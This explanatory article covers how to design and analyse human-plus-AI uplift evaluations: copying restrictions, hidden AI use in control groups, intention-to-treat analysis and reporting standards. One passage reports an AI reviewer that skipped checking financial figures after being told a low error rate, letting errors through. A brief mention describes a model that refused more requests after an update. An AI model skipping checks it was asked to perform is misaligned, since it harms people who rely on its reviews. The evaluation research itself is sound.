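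An evaluator who allows copying can still measure what people learned from the task by testing them afterwards without AI. Cruces and colleagues asked all participants to state the root cause of the business problem and answer two multiple-choice questions about the material. Among people with less education, those who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had worked without it. Among people with more education, the gain was smaller and could be due to chance. Heavy users of the assistant did much better on these questions if they had also spent time and effort on the task, but they chose how hard to work, so the effort itself may not explain their higher scores.

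Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found less encouraging results among developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the library and their ability to read and debug code, without saving much time on average. The questions in the Argentine study covered only the task people had just done, so they were probably an easier test of learning. Both studies used a later test to measure what people had learned separately from what they had produced, which a ban on copying would not have done.

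### When copying takes judgement

Someone who checks an AI's answer, finds it correct and submits it unchanged has done what most evaluators hope for. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, showed that people can copy selectively. They asked 34 employees of a large company to answer eight questions about its personnel policies, such as how many days of maternity leave someone gets. For each question, participants had the relevant policy document and an AI-written answer that they could use, edit or ignore. Four of the AI's answers were correct, and the other four were not supported by the policy documents.

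Participants used some of the AI's text in 92% of the tasks where the AI was right and 13% of those where it was wrong, or about 125 and 18 tasks respectively. A rule against using the AI's text would therefore have prevented about seven good decisions for every bad one.

A restriction on copying would also have been hard to enforce. Reviewers judged that participants had used the AI's text in 142 tasks, but in 45 of these the participant never pressed the copy button. One participant first wrote that they did not have the information. After seeing the AI's unsupported answer, they submitted a reworded version of it.

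This defence of copying works only if the AI makes mistakes that people can find. But if the AI is almost always right, restricting copying does not help either, because it stops some people from submitting correct answers without adding errors that would help the evaluator tell careful participants from careless ones.

### Retyping the question in ChatBench

*ChatBench* is a good test of whether a restriction affects other behaviour, because it took an ordinary benchmark and restricted how people could pass its questions to the AI. Chang and colleagues took questions from five parts of MMLU: elementary, high school and college mathematics, conceptual physics, and moral scenarios. They removed questions with errors, then recruited 650 people through Prolific for the main study. Each person answered three questions alone and nine with an unnamed chatbot, either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. A random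 half could use the chatbot immediately, and the others first had to answer each question on their own. Participants earned $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. The dataset, which includes two pilot studies, contains 7,336 conversations.

People using the chatbot could not copy the text of the question and had to send at least one message before moving on. The instructions also warned that the researchers would flag low-effort conversations, such as one that said only "hi".

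Chang and colleagues give several reasons for disabling copying. It made outside tools such as ChatGPT harder to use, and it prevented trivial conversations in which someone only pasted the question. They also wanted to imitate people with a question of their own, who usually have it in their heads and so have nothing to paste. Finally, they already had an estimate of what pasting would score from their "free-text" test, which they ran 50 times per question. They gave each model the full question and answer options with no further instructions, without constraining the reply, and used GPT-4o to pick out the answer.

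The table compares that estimate with the scores of people who could use the chatbot immediately. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Subject | People with GPT-4o | GPT-4o, full question | People with Llama | Llama, full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 92 | 99 | 86 | 88 |
| High school mathematics | 70 | 85 | 62 | 64 |
| College mathematics | 52 | 73 | 46 | 41 |
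| Conceptual physics | 84 | 97 | 67 | 62 |
| Moral scenarios | 79 | 72 | 72 | 49 |

With GPT-4o, someone who pasted every question would have scored 7 to 21 points more than the participants did in every subject except moral scenarios. With Llama, pasting would have raised scores by at most two points and lowered them by 23 in moral scenarios.

Whether people with GPT-4o outperform GPT-4o alone depends on how the model is tested on its own. Chang and colleagues also ran the more common test, in which the model must reply with a single letter and so cannot work through the problem. On elementary mathematics, GPT-4o scored 74% that way and 99% in free text. Its letter-only average, weighted by the number of questions, is 71%, the figure Riedl and Weidmann used for GPT-4o alone. People with GPT-4o averaged about 78%, seven points above the letter-only score but nine below the free-text score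 of 87%. The apparent complementarity with GPT-4o therefore disappears when the comparison is with someone who pastes the question and reads the reply. By the same comparison, people with Llama still score about five points higher than Llama alone.

The rules did not stop people from copying answers. In 34% of the conversations, the participant typed in the question almost word for word, got an answer and submitted it. Some of these people may have checked the answer first, but apart from the extra typing, they followed the same steps as someone who copies.

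Retyping probably changed what the other participants asked. One question says that a number rounded to the nearest hundred gives 500, and asks which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 it could not have been. Someone who leaves out the options gets at best a general explanation of rounding. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the person ended up wrong on a question that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 free-text runs. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%, so most of these people never received a correct answer that they could have rejected.

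No group could paste the question, so it is unknown how much of this loss the copying rule caused. People also leave out details when they ask their own questions, as the medical conversations in the study by Bean and colleagues showed, and this supports the rule for everyday questions. The case for the rule is weaker for a college mathematics problem with four answer options, because a student normally has such a problem on a page or screen and can copy or photograph it.

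A score obtained under a rule against copying therefore measures how people do when they have to put the question into their own words. To estimate how people would score in ordinary use, an evaluator would need to know how many of them paste the question. If half of GPT-4o's users pasted high school mathematics questions and accepted the reply, and the rest behaved like the participants, the average score would be 77.5%, compared with 70% in the test.

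Requiring participants to message the AI is a smaller intervention, but it rules out part of selective deference, because someone who knows the answer can't give it without consulting the AI first. Among people who answered alone first, the chatbot conversation turned 54% of wrong answers into right ones and 10% of right answers into wrong ones. Some of that 10% might have stayed right if confident participants could have skipped the conversation.

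### Holding back the AI until people have started

Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tested a restriction against free use of a chatbot. Participants wrote an essay of at least 200 words about the four-day working week, using summaries of four studies. Afterwards, all of them judged eight AI-written passages about the same studies without AI help. Half of the passages contained an error. The 398 people in the analysis worked under one of four conditions:

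- One group had no AI.
- One group had a chatbot that would write text from the start.
- One group started with an assistant that gave guidance but would not write the essay. It offered to write text once the participant's draft contained a position and at least one argument for it.
- One group had the same two-stage assistant, but the second stage unlocked after a delay copied from someone in the previous group, whatever the participant had written by then.

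| | Chatbot from the start | Unlocked by an argument | Unlocked by a matched delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the essay copied from the AI | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Prompts per person | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Minutes spent on the essay | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Errors found and correctly classified | 38% | 44% | 45% |

Requiring people to write an argument first substantially reduced copying. It probably kept some people from copying most or all of their essay, rather than slightly reducing how much everyone copied. With the ordinary chatbot, the copied share averaged 47% with a standard deviation of 44 points, so many essays must have been close to either 0% or 100% AI text.

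Participants who had to write an argument first reported slightly more effort than those with the ordinary chatbot (5.15 out of 7, compared with 4.47), but not clearly more frustration or time pressure. They spent almost five minutes longer on the essay and saved about the same amount of time when judging the passages. Su and colleagues suggest this was because they had already done some of the thinking. The difference in errors found and classified could be due to chance. The researchers did not grade the essays for quality, but the two groups' essays were similar in length and number of argumentative elements.

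Requiring an argument did not clearly reduce copying more than a delay did, but that comparison is weak. Su and colleagues recruited the delay group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and 34 of its 94 members submitted their essays before the AI offered to write any text. Some of the 34 had finished early, and for 14 a faulty timer failed to unlock the AI's writing help. Most people who did get that help had not yet written the required argument when it unlocked, and 16 of them still had an empty page.

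The restriction also changed which tool people used. Participants who had to write an argument first sent 81% of their prompts to the guidance-only assistant, and more than half of those who unlocked text generation never used it. Their lower copying rate may come from the different assistant as well as from the wait for text generation. An evaluator who wants to know how people use an ordinary chatbot would be testing a different product if they added this restriction.

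### Asking people to think first

Other designs leave the AI unchanged but try to make people reflect before they accept its answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) called these cognitive forcing functions. Their versions made people decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, made them wait for it, or let them choose whether and when to see it. According to Ashktorab and colleagues, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, but people rated the most effective ones lowest.

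Buçinca and colleagues tested decisions between fixed options, and the study of personnel questions adapted the idea to written answers. Each participant used one of three designs on half of the tasks and no special design on the rest. One group had to write an answer before seeing the AI's, another had to read the policy document first, and a third saw highlights on the parts of the document that most resembled the AI's answer.

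The designs had little visible effect. Answers were slightly better with them, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.079). The paper's introduction nonetheless says that quality improved. Participants used the AI's text about equally often with and without the designs, and the designs did not clearly reduce the harm from wrong AI answers. With only 34 people split between three designs, the study could easily have missed a useful effect.

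Participants noticed the extra work. One who had to answer first said it was faster to review the AI's suggestion and check it against the document than to start from nothing. On tasks where participants in the answer-first group did not have to answer first, they used the AI's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% in the highlighting group. Ashktorab and colleagues suspect that people were making up for the earlier effort. The evidence is weak (p = 0.091), but if they are right, restricting copying on some items can increase it on others. Results from a benchmark that mixes restricted and unrestricted items would then be misleading for both kinds.

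Written answers also allow a mistake that is impossible when people choose between options. Some participants pasted the AI's wrong answer and added the correct one. One participant, answering a question about booking a hotel for a private trip, wrote that the customer could of course use the corporate card, then said to book with a personal card. The participant had found the right information, but the customer received contradictory instructions.

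In *ChatBench*, a larger test, Chang and colleagues randomly assigned whether people answered before consulting the model. Answering first changed accuracy by no more than three points in any subject with GPT-4o, but raised it by two to six points in all five subjects with Llama. No single difference is convincing, but the pattern would make sense if people tend to keep an answer they have already worked out, since that helps most with Llama, the weaker model.

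Restrictions can also backfire by adding effort in the wrong place, as happened when Beck and colleagues required participants in their emissions experiment to type corrections.

### Telling people that there are errors

An evaluator can leave copying unrestricted but warn participants that some of the AI's output is wrong, which makes careless copying risky. Ashktorab and colleagues gave a similar warning, telling participants that the AI might not always be accurate and that they should verify its answers against the document. The low use of wrong answers (13%) is consistent with the warning having worked, but the study had no unwarned group for comparison. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so participants would soon have become suspicious anyway. Almost a quarter of them also knew the subject because they worked in human resources.

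People who are looking for errors still miss many of them. When Su and colleagues asked participants to judge whether each passage was sound, participants identified only 49% of the flawed ones, even with the source summaries in front of them. The programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues were also warned, and they still missed most of the silent defects in the first round. A warning may persuade people to check without giving them the skill to find the problem.

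Whether to tell participants about seeded errors depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. If participants are told, the correction rate measures how well they find mistakes when they know some exist. If they are not, it also depends on whether they think to look, which is closer to everyday use. Assigning the warning at random would show how much difference it makes, but would require a larger sample.

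### Hidden AI use in the no-AI group

Even an evaluation that allows all copying in the AI group has to prevent it in the no-AI group. If people there secretly use AI, their scores rise and the measured uplift shrinks. Complementarity is less vulnerable because people's unaided score doesn't affect it when the AI outperforms them.

Cruces and colleagues tried to measure how many people in the no-AI group used AI anyway. They told participants not to consult outside sources or leave the page, showed a reminder to anyone who left, and saved a copy of each reply every minute. In the no-AI group, 31% left the page during the task. The researchers searched these people's drafts for direct signs of AI use, such as emojis or fragments of a chatbot conversation, and for jumps in word count as large as those of people who had used the study's assistant. They found direct signs in the drafts of 6%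 of the no-AI group and sudden jumps in those of another 7%, for a total of 13%.

The figure could be too high or too low. It may count participants as AI users when they wrote a draft in another program and pasted it in, and it would miss anyone who asked a chatbot on a phone and typed out the reply without leaving the page. Leaving the page is weak evidence by itself, since 19% of the people who had an assistant also did so.

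If hidden users gain as much from AI as open ones, then

measured uplift = (share using AI openly − share using it secretly) × gain per user

Among people with less education, 81% of those with access to the assistant used it, and an estimated 11% of those without access secretly used AI, a difference of 70 percentage points. Without secret use, the difference would have been 81 points, and the measured uplift would have been about 1.44 standard deviations instead of 1.24. Among people with more education, the shares were 86% and 15%, and the same calculation raises the uplift from 0.83 to about 1.01. Secret use on this scale therefore reduces the measured effect by roughly a seventh.

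Preventing unauthorised AI use is harder in longer studies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that participants may use commercial AI "after hours" or share information with people who have access, and that performance bonuses give them a reason to break the rules. It suggests barring the no-AI group from certain search engines and websites. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists porous real-world settings as a recurring difficulty in those interviews. The guidelines recommend tracking what participants use with browser extensions, activity logs or screen recordings. They also recommend giving both groups the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the no-AI group, so that a difference in layout is not mistaken for an effect of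 AI.

Chang and colleagues relied mainly on deterrence. They made participants acknowledge several times that they would not use outside tools, and warned that breaking the rule could affect their pay. To check whether the bonus had encouraged cheating, they compared a pilot that paid for correct answers with one that did not. Accuracy was only about three points higher with the bonus. When people switched from a wrong answer to a right one after using the chatbot, the chatbot had given the new answer in 63 of 66 cases. This is fairly good evidence that people used the assigned chatbot when they had one. It is weaker evidence that they avoided outside help on the questions they answered alone, where such help would distort uplift most.

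Su and colleagues blocked copying and pasting between the study and other windows in both directions while people wrote their essays. Participants could still copy from the supplied summaries and from the study's own assistant. The block applied to everyone, so the experiment cannot show how much hidden AI use it prevented, and it would not stop someone from retyping text from a phone. But the block is better targeted than disabling copying of the question text, because it makes outside AI harder to use without changing what people can do with the AI under test. Removing suspected AI users after the session instead can leave two groups that are no longer comparable.

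### Matching the rule to the question

The table lists the questions an evaluation may be designed to answer and the copying rule that suits each one. Blocking the clipboard to outside windows is compatible with all of them.

| What the evaluation asks | Rule on copying | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when people get the tool? | Allow it, and make use of the AI optional | A no-AI group, with tracking of outside AI use |
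| Could AI help a novice do harm? | Allow it | A no-AI group, with tracking that covers the whole study period |
| Do people with AI outperform the AI alone? | Allow it | An AI-alone score based on the full question and a free-text reply |
| What do people contribute when the AI fails? | Allow it, but choose tasks on which it scores little | An up-to-date estimate of each item's AI floor |
| How well do people put a question into their own words? | Disable copying of the question text | A comparison group that can paste |
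| Do people think to look for the AI's mistakes? | Allow it, with unannounced seeded errors | Correct output mixed in with the errors |
| Can people find mistakes when they know some exist? | Allow it, with announced seeded errors | The same warning for everyone |
| Does a delay or a first attempt improve people's work? | Assign the restriction at random | Separate measures of copying, quality and effort |
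| What do people learn from working with AI? | Allow it during the task | A later test without AI for both groups |

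## Analysing results when some participants copied

An evaluator who allows copying may find afterwards that part of the AI group pasted in every answer. Removing these people after random assignment because they contributed nothing usually makes the uplift estimate too high or too low.

### Why dropping copiers breaks the comparison

Random assignment makes the AI group and the no-AI group alike, on average, in ability and every other characteristic they had beforehand, so evaluators can attribute a later difference in scores to the AI. Copying happens after assignment and only in the AI group, since the others have nothing to copy. If evaluators drop the copiers, they compare a selected part of the AI group with the whole no-AI group.

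Suppose half the participants in each group are strong at the task and would score 80 without AI, and the other half are weak and would score 40. With AI, the strong participants check its answers and the weak ones copy them.

| | Strong half | Weak half | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| With AI | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Gain | 10 | 30 | 20 |

The true average gain is 20 points. If the evaluator drops the copiers, the AI group's average becomes 90 and the uplift appears to be 90 − 60 = 30, although the remaining participants gained only 10. The other 20 points are the gap that existed between strong participants and the average participant before anyone used the AI.

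Excluding copiers can also make a useful tool look harmful. Suppose the strong participants decide that the AI is reliable, copy its answers and score 85, while the weak ones work through its answers and score 55. The true gain is 10 points, but without the copiers the AI group averages 55, five points below the no-AI group.

Removing people who secretly used AI from the no-AI group causes a similar problem. The practitioners interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) suggested monitoring that group and removing rule-breakers, or offering an amnesty in which people can admit to using AI without penalty. In the table's example, suppose half of the weak people in the no-AI group secretly use AI and score 70. If the evaluator keeps them, the group averages 67.5 and the measured uplift is 12.5. If the evaluator removes them, the average is 66.7, because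 fewer weak people are left, and the uplift is 13.3. Removing them therefore recovers less than one of the 7.5 points of uplift hidden by the secret AI use.

Excluding participants distorts the comparison less when each person works both with and without AI. Welzel and Vincent's writing study used this design and excluded people suspected of using other models. Each exclusion removed a person from both conditions, so the two sets of texts still came from the same people. But the results describe only the participants who stayed.

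### Analysing everyone as assigned

The standard solution is an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps every participant in the group they were assigned to, whatever they did there. The EQUATOR Network's *21b. Definition of who is included in each analysis*, which explains one item of CONSORT, a widely used checklist for reporting randomised trials, describes this as the preferred approach in medicine. In the example, this analysis gives the correct 20 points without assuming anything about who copied or why.

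The analysis requires a result for every participant. If weak participants in the no-AI group give up and the evaluator leaves them out, that group's average rises and the measured uplift shrinks. Filling in the missing scores with estimates removes this bias only under strong assumptions about why people dropped out. For a benchmark, the simplest solution is often to count an unfinished task as a failure, provided the rules said so from the start.

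The measured uplift is the effect of offering the AI to this particular mix of people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a complier-average effect as a secondary analysis to estimate the effect of using it. Like the earlier correction for hidden AI use, this divides the measured uplift by the difference between the two groups in the share of people who used AI. In the example with secret users, 25% of the no-AI group and everyone in the other group used AI, so the estimate is 12.5 ÷ 0.75 = 16.7 points. That is the correct average gain for people who use AI only when the study gives it to them.

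The calculation assumes that being in the AI group changes people's scores only if they use the AI. Evaluators therefore can't adapt it to copying by replacing the share who used AI with the share who copied. In the first example, that would give a gain of 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40 points for copiers, when their true gain is 30, because the 20 points also include the checkers' gain.

### Estimating the gain for copiers and checkers

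To measure the effect of copying, an evaluator can randomly assign participants to three groups: no AI, AI with free copying, and AI with limited copying. If the weak participants in the example would score only 60 under the restriction, the limited-copying group averages 75, so the restriction lowers the average by five points. This comparison is sound, but it measures every effect of the restriction, including any side effects such as extra typing, and it needs more participants.

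Another option is to test everyone's ability before assigning them to groups, then compare strong participants with strong and weak with weak. In the example, this shows gains of 10 and 30 points. The pre-test does not have to be perfect. If it puts 20% of each half in the wrong category, the gains appear to be 14 and 26, which understates the difference between the halves but leaves the average at 20.

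The guidelines recommend measuring participants' subject knowledge and experience with AI beforehand, then assigning them to groups balanced on both. They warn that testing whether an effect differs between subgroups takes about four times as many participants as testing the overall effect. A pre-test also lets researchers compare gains by ability, but not between participants who copied the AI's answers and those who checked them, unless ability determines who copies.

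Principal stratification sorts participants by whether they would copy or check if they had the AI. People in the no-AI group also have this trait, although nobody observes it there. Because assignment was random, would-be copiers make up about the same share of both groups. In the example, half of the AI group checked, so about half of the no-AI group would have checked if they had been given the AI.

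The evaluator doesn't know which half of the group without AI would have checked the AI's answers. If these would-be checkers are the best-scoring half, they average 80 without AI, and if they are the worst-scoring half, they average 40. Since checkers score 90 with AI, their gain is between 10 and 50 points. Further assumptions narrow the range.

| Assumption | Gain for checkers | Gain for copiers |
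|---|---|---|
| Random assignment only | 10 to 50 | −10 to 30 |
| Unaided, would-be checkers score at least as well on average as would-be copiers | 10 to 30 | 10 to 30 |
| The pre-test shows exactly who would check and who would copy | 10 | 30 |

The evaluator's 30-point estimate, which came from dropping copiers, is the top of the checkers' range in the second row. It is correct only if participants who would check are no better at the task than anyone else.

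Many participants copy some answers and check others, so the evaluator has to choose a cut-off for who counts as having copied. The evaluator often can't tell from the logs whether someone checked at all. In a small study, the ranges may be too wide to be useful.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and argues that uplift studies should not aim for formal hypothesis tests. After trial runs of a laboratory protocol with volunteers, it recommends describing in detail how AI changes the way people work. This is good advice for a study of a dozen people, but it does not help someone deciding whether a model crosses a risk threshold, because a description of how people used the AI cannot show how well they would have done without it.

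### When exclusion is defensible

Excluding participants is safe if the rule was fixed in advance, applies equally to both groups and uses only information that the assignment could not have affected. For example, a study could exclude people who failed a language test before being assigned to a group, or who registered twice under different names.

An exclusion rule can bias the comparison even if it is the same for both groups. Suppose an evaluator removes everyone who finishes in under five minutes. Almost nobody can finish that fast without AI, so the rule removes copiers from the AI group and hardly anyone from the other. Attention checks and minimum scores, which the guidelines suggest for quality control, carry the same risk if participants face them after assignment.

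Under the guidelines, researchers should also register such rules beforehand, report how many people they removed and why, and give the results with and without the exclusions. In the first example, readers would see uplifts of 30 and 20 points and know that 10 of the 30 points depended on whom the evaluator removed.

Excluding copiers is also reasonable when the comparison does not involve the no-AI group. An evaluator can report that participants who checked the AI's answers scored 90 and the AI alone scored 70, since the AI's score does not depend on who took part. But the 20-point difference applies only to the people who chose to check.

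### Counting time and errors together

Accepting an answer unchecked is the fastest way to use an AI, so copying can make a tool look efficient. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of two analysts with an AI draft of a financial brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and submits it unchecked after six minutes. If everyone worked like the first analyst, the AI would save 62% of the time. If half worked like the second, it would save 78%, and the extra saving would come entirely from skipped checks.

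Lijo proposes reporting the cost per error at which the time saved stops being worthwhile:

break-even cost = τ × *T* ÷ δ

Here *T* is the average time without AI, τ is the share of it that the AI saves, and δ is the increase in the probability that the finished work contains an error. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and leads to errors in three more tasks per 100, the break-even time is 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes. The tool is worth using if an error takes less than ten hours to fix. If a tool makes people slower but more accurate, it is worth using only if an error takes longer than the break-even time to fix.

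The break-even figure can be low, as it was for the consultants studied by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. On the task outside the model's abilities, those without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100, so they came out ahead only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix, and few wrong recommendations to a client would be fixed that quickly.

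To use the formula, evaluators need to audit the finished work of both groups without knowing who had access to AI. They should also include every participant, because dropping the copiers would remove the quickest work and much of the work with errors.

The result also depends on how evaluators average the times. Lijo reanalysed a METR experiment in which 16 experienced developers did 246 programming tasks, some with AI and some without. The developers took 19% longer with AI when measured by the average proportional change, but 24% longer when measured by average hours. Because each task was done only once, the share of tasks on which AI saved time could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

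### How much checking is worthwhile?

Lijo also models how long a sensible person would check an AI draft that contains an error with probability *q*. If there is an error, someone who keeps looking finds it after κ minutes on average, and the probability of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ). Fixing an error takes *R* minutes, and missing one adds *c* minutes later.

Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average, that is, as long as *q* × (*c* − *R*) × e^(−*V*/κ) ÷ κ is greater than 1. Setting this equal to 1 gives the best checking time:

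*V* = κ × ln(*q* ÷ *t*), where *t* = κ ÷ (*c* − *R*)

If the AI's error rate is below the threshold *t*, checking is not worth the time. With κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. For an AI that errs in 10% of drafts, the best checking time is about 12 minutes. At 1%, it is less than one minute.

The share of drafts that still contain an error after this much checking is *q* × e^(−*V*/κ), which equals *t*, or 0.85% in both cases. A better AI therefore saves time but does not make the finished work more accurate until it is good enough to need no checking. The exact result depends on the assumed detection curve, and Lijo found that it fails for other curves.

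People who overestimate the AI check too little. If they believe its error rate is a tenth of the true one, and the true rate is above 8.5%, they save about 12 minutes per task but let through ten times as many errors. Once those errors are counted, they lose 33.5 minutes per task overall. People who underestimate the AI by the same factor lose only about seven minutes.

Lijo tested part of this model in an experiment that used AI models as reviewers instead of people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed financial briefs containing nine figures and could look up each figure in the company filings. The experimenter had introduced errors into some of the figures. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost.

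| 40 drafts, of which 30% contained an error | Told 30% | Told 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with no lookups | 0 | 29 |
| Briefs with an error after review | 0% | 22.5% |

When the model was told that only 3% of drafts contained an error, it made 7.2 fewer lookups per brief. It corrected the error every time it looked up a figure that exposed it, so it missed errors only because it checked less. Instructing the model to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews with this instruction, the model called the 3% figure unverified but did not check any figures.

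This is weak evidence of how people would behave. By the stated figures, nine lookups take 27 minutes and a missed error loses 600, so a full check is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. A reviewer who believed the 3% figure was therefore right to skip it. In a related test with accurate error rates, 96% of reviews checked either nothing or everything, whereas the theory predicts gradual changes. People rarely have such explicit figures and may check part of a draft. The experiment does show how a false accuracy figure could distort a human study if participants believe it.

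### When the agent hardly needs help

The case for measuring time is strongest when the AI alone already scores near the maximum, because people then have almost no room to improve on its accuracy. For example, CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce a research paper's result by running its code. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version of the benchmark, and the next four solved 38 each.

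Nadgir and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment on how much time an agent saves. Five of them each tried to reproduce one result from each of ten papers, using an agent based on GPT-5.4 for five papers and no AI for the other five. They made 50 attempts on 20 papers in machine learning and social science, with a three-hour limit for each attempt. At least one person tried each paper with the agent and at least one tried it without.

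Attempts without AI took an estimated 2.11 times as long as attempts with the agent (p = 0.002). The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the 25 attempts without AI reached the time limit and none with the agent did. Dropping the five unfinished attempts would have removed the slowest work from only one group and made the agent look less useful.

In 19 of the 25 attempts with the agent, the agent did all the work after the person had started it. The experiment therefore measured automation more than collaboration. In the other six, people clarified the task, made suggestions or redirected the agent, in one case after major errors. The instructions may have affected how many attempts included such input, since they told the agent to stop and ask for help after failing two or three times at the same problem. An evaluator who dropped the 19 attempts as copying would be left with those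 in which the agent had the most trouble.

The experiment can't show how much accuracy, if any, was lost in exchange for the time saved. Nadgir and colleagues had no verified answers apart from the published results, and they did not assess whether attempts were correct. Without an error rate for each group, nobody can calculate a break-even cost. The experiment also had no agent-only condition on the 20 papers, so the value of the six human interventions is unknown. The participants were co-authors who knew when they were using AI, and a result from five people may not apply to other researchers.

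### What a report should disclose

Published benchmarks often omit basic facts about the people they tested. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text, and found that 49 included a human baseline but only one stated how much time people had. These baselines measure people working without AI, and a human-plus-AI result depends on even more details.

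Existing guidance covers some of what a study should report. For human baselines, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends reporting the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the AI's. The 33 guidelines for randomised trials add exclusions, time spent and how people used the AI. But none of the 33 recommends reporting an AI-alone score or splitting results by whether the AI was right, and without these a reader can't tell what people contributed.

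| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The AI-alone score on the same items, with the same question text, tools and time | People may seem to outperform the AI only because it had a harder test |
| Both groups' scores on items the AI got right and items it got wrong | The total can stay the same while people catch fewer errors |
| The distribution of acceptance across participants | An average of 50% could mean that everyone kept half of the AI's text, or that half of them kept all of it |
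| Exclusions from each group, with reasons, and the result for everyone as assigned | Selection can create or hide an uplift |
| Pay, feedback and anything participants were told about the AI's accuracy | These affect how much people check |
| Time limits, time spent and the number of unfinished tasks in each group | Fast work may be unchecked work |
| The exact model version, its settings and the dates of the study | A score available from copying may be out of date within months |

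The model can change during a study. METR (2026) reports that four new frontier models came out during one biology trial. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described a model that began refusing more requests after an update, although its name had not changed. If the update reaches everyone at the same point in the study, the comparison between groups may still be fair, but it no longer measures the effect of one fixed model. Evaluators can deal with this by using a frozen version, if the developer offers one, or by recording the date of every session.

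Developers sometimes withhold details for security or commercial reasons. Another practitioner said it was often hard to tell from developers' published model reports whether participants had a day or a week. Developers are justified in withholding the steps of a dangerous procedure, and Paskov and colleagues describe a compromise in which approved reviewers see more than the public. But disclosing pay, time limits, exclusions or the share of participants who copied seems unlikely to help anyone do harm.
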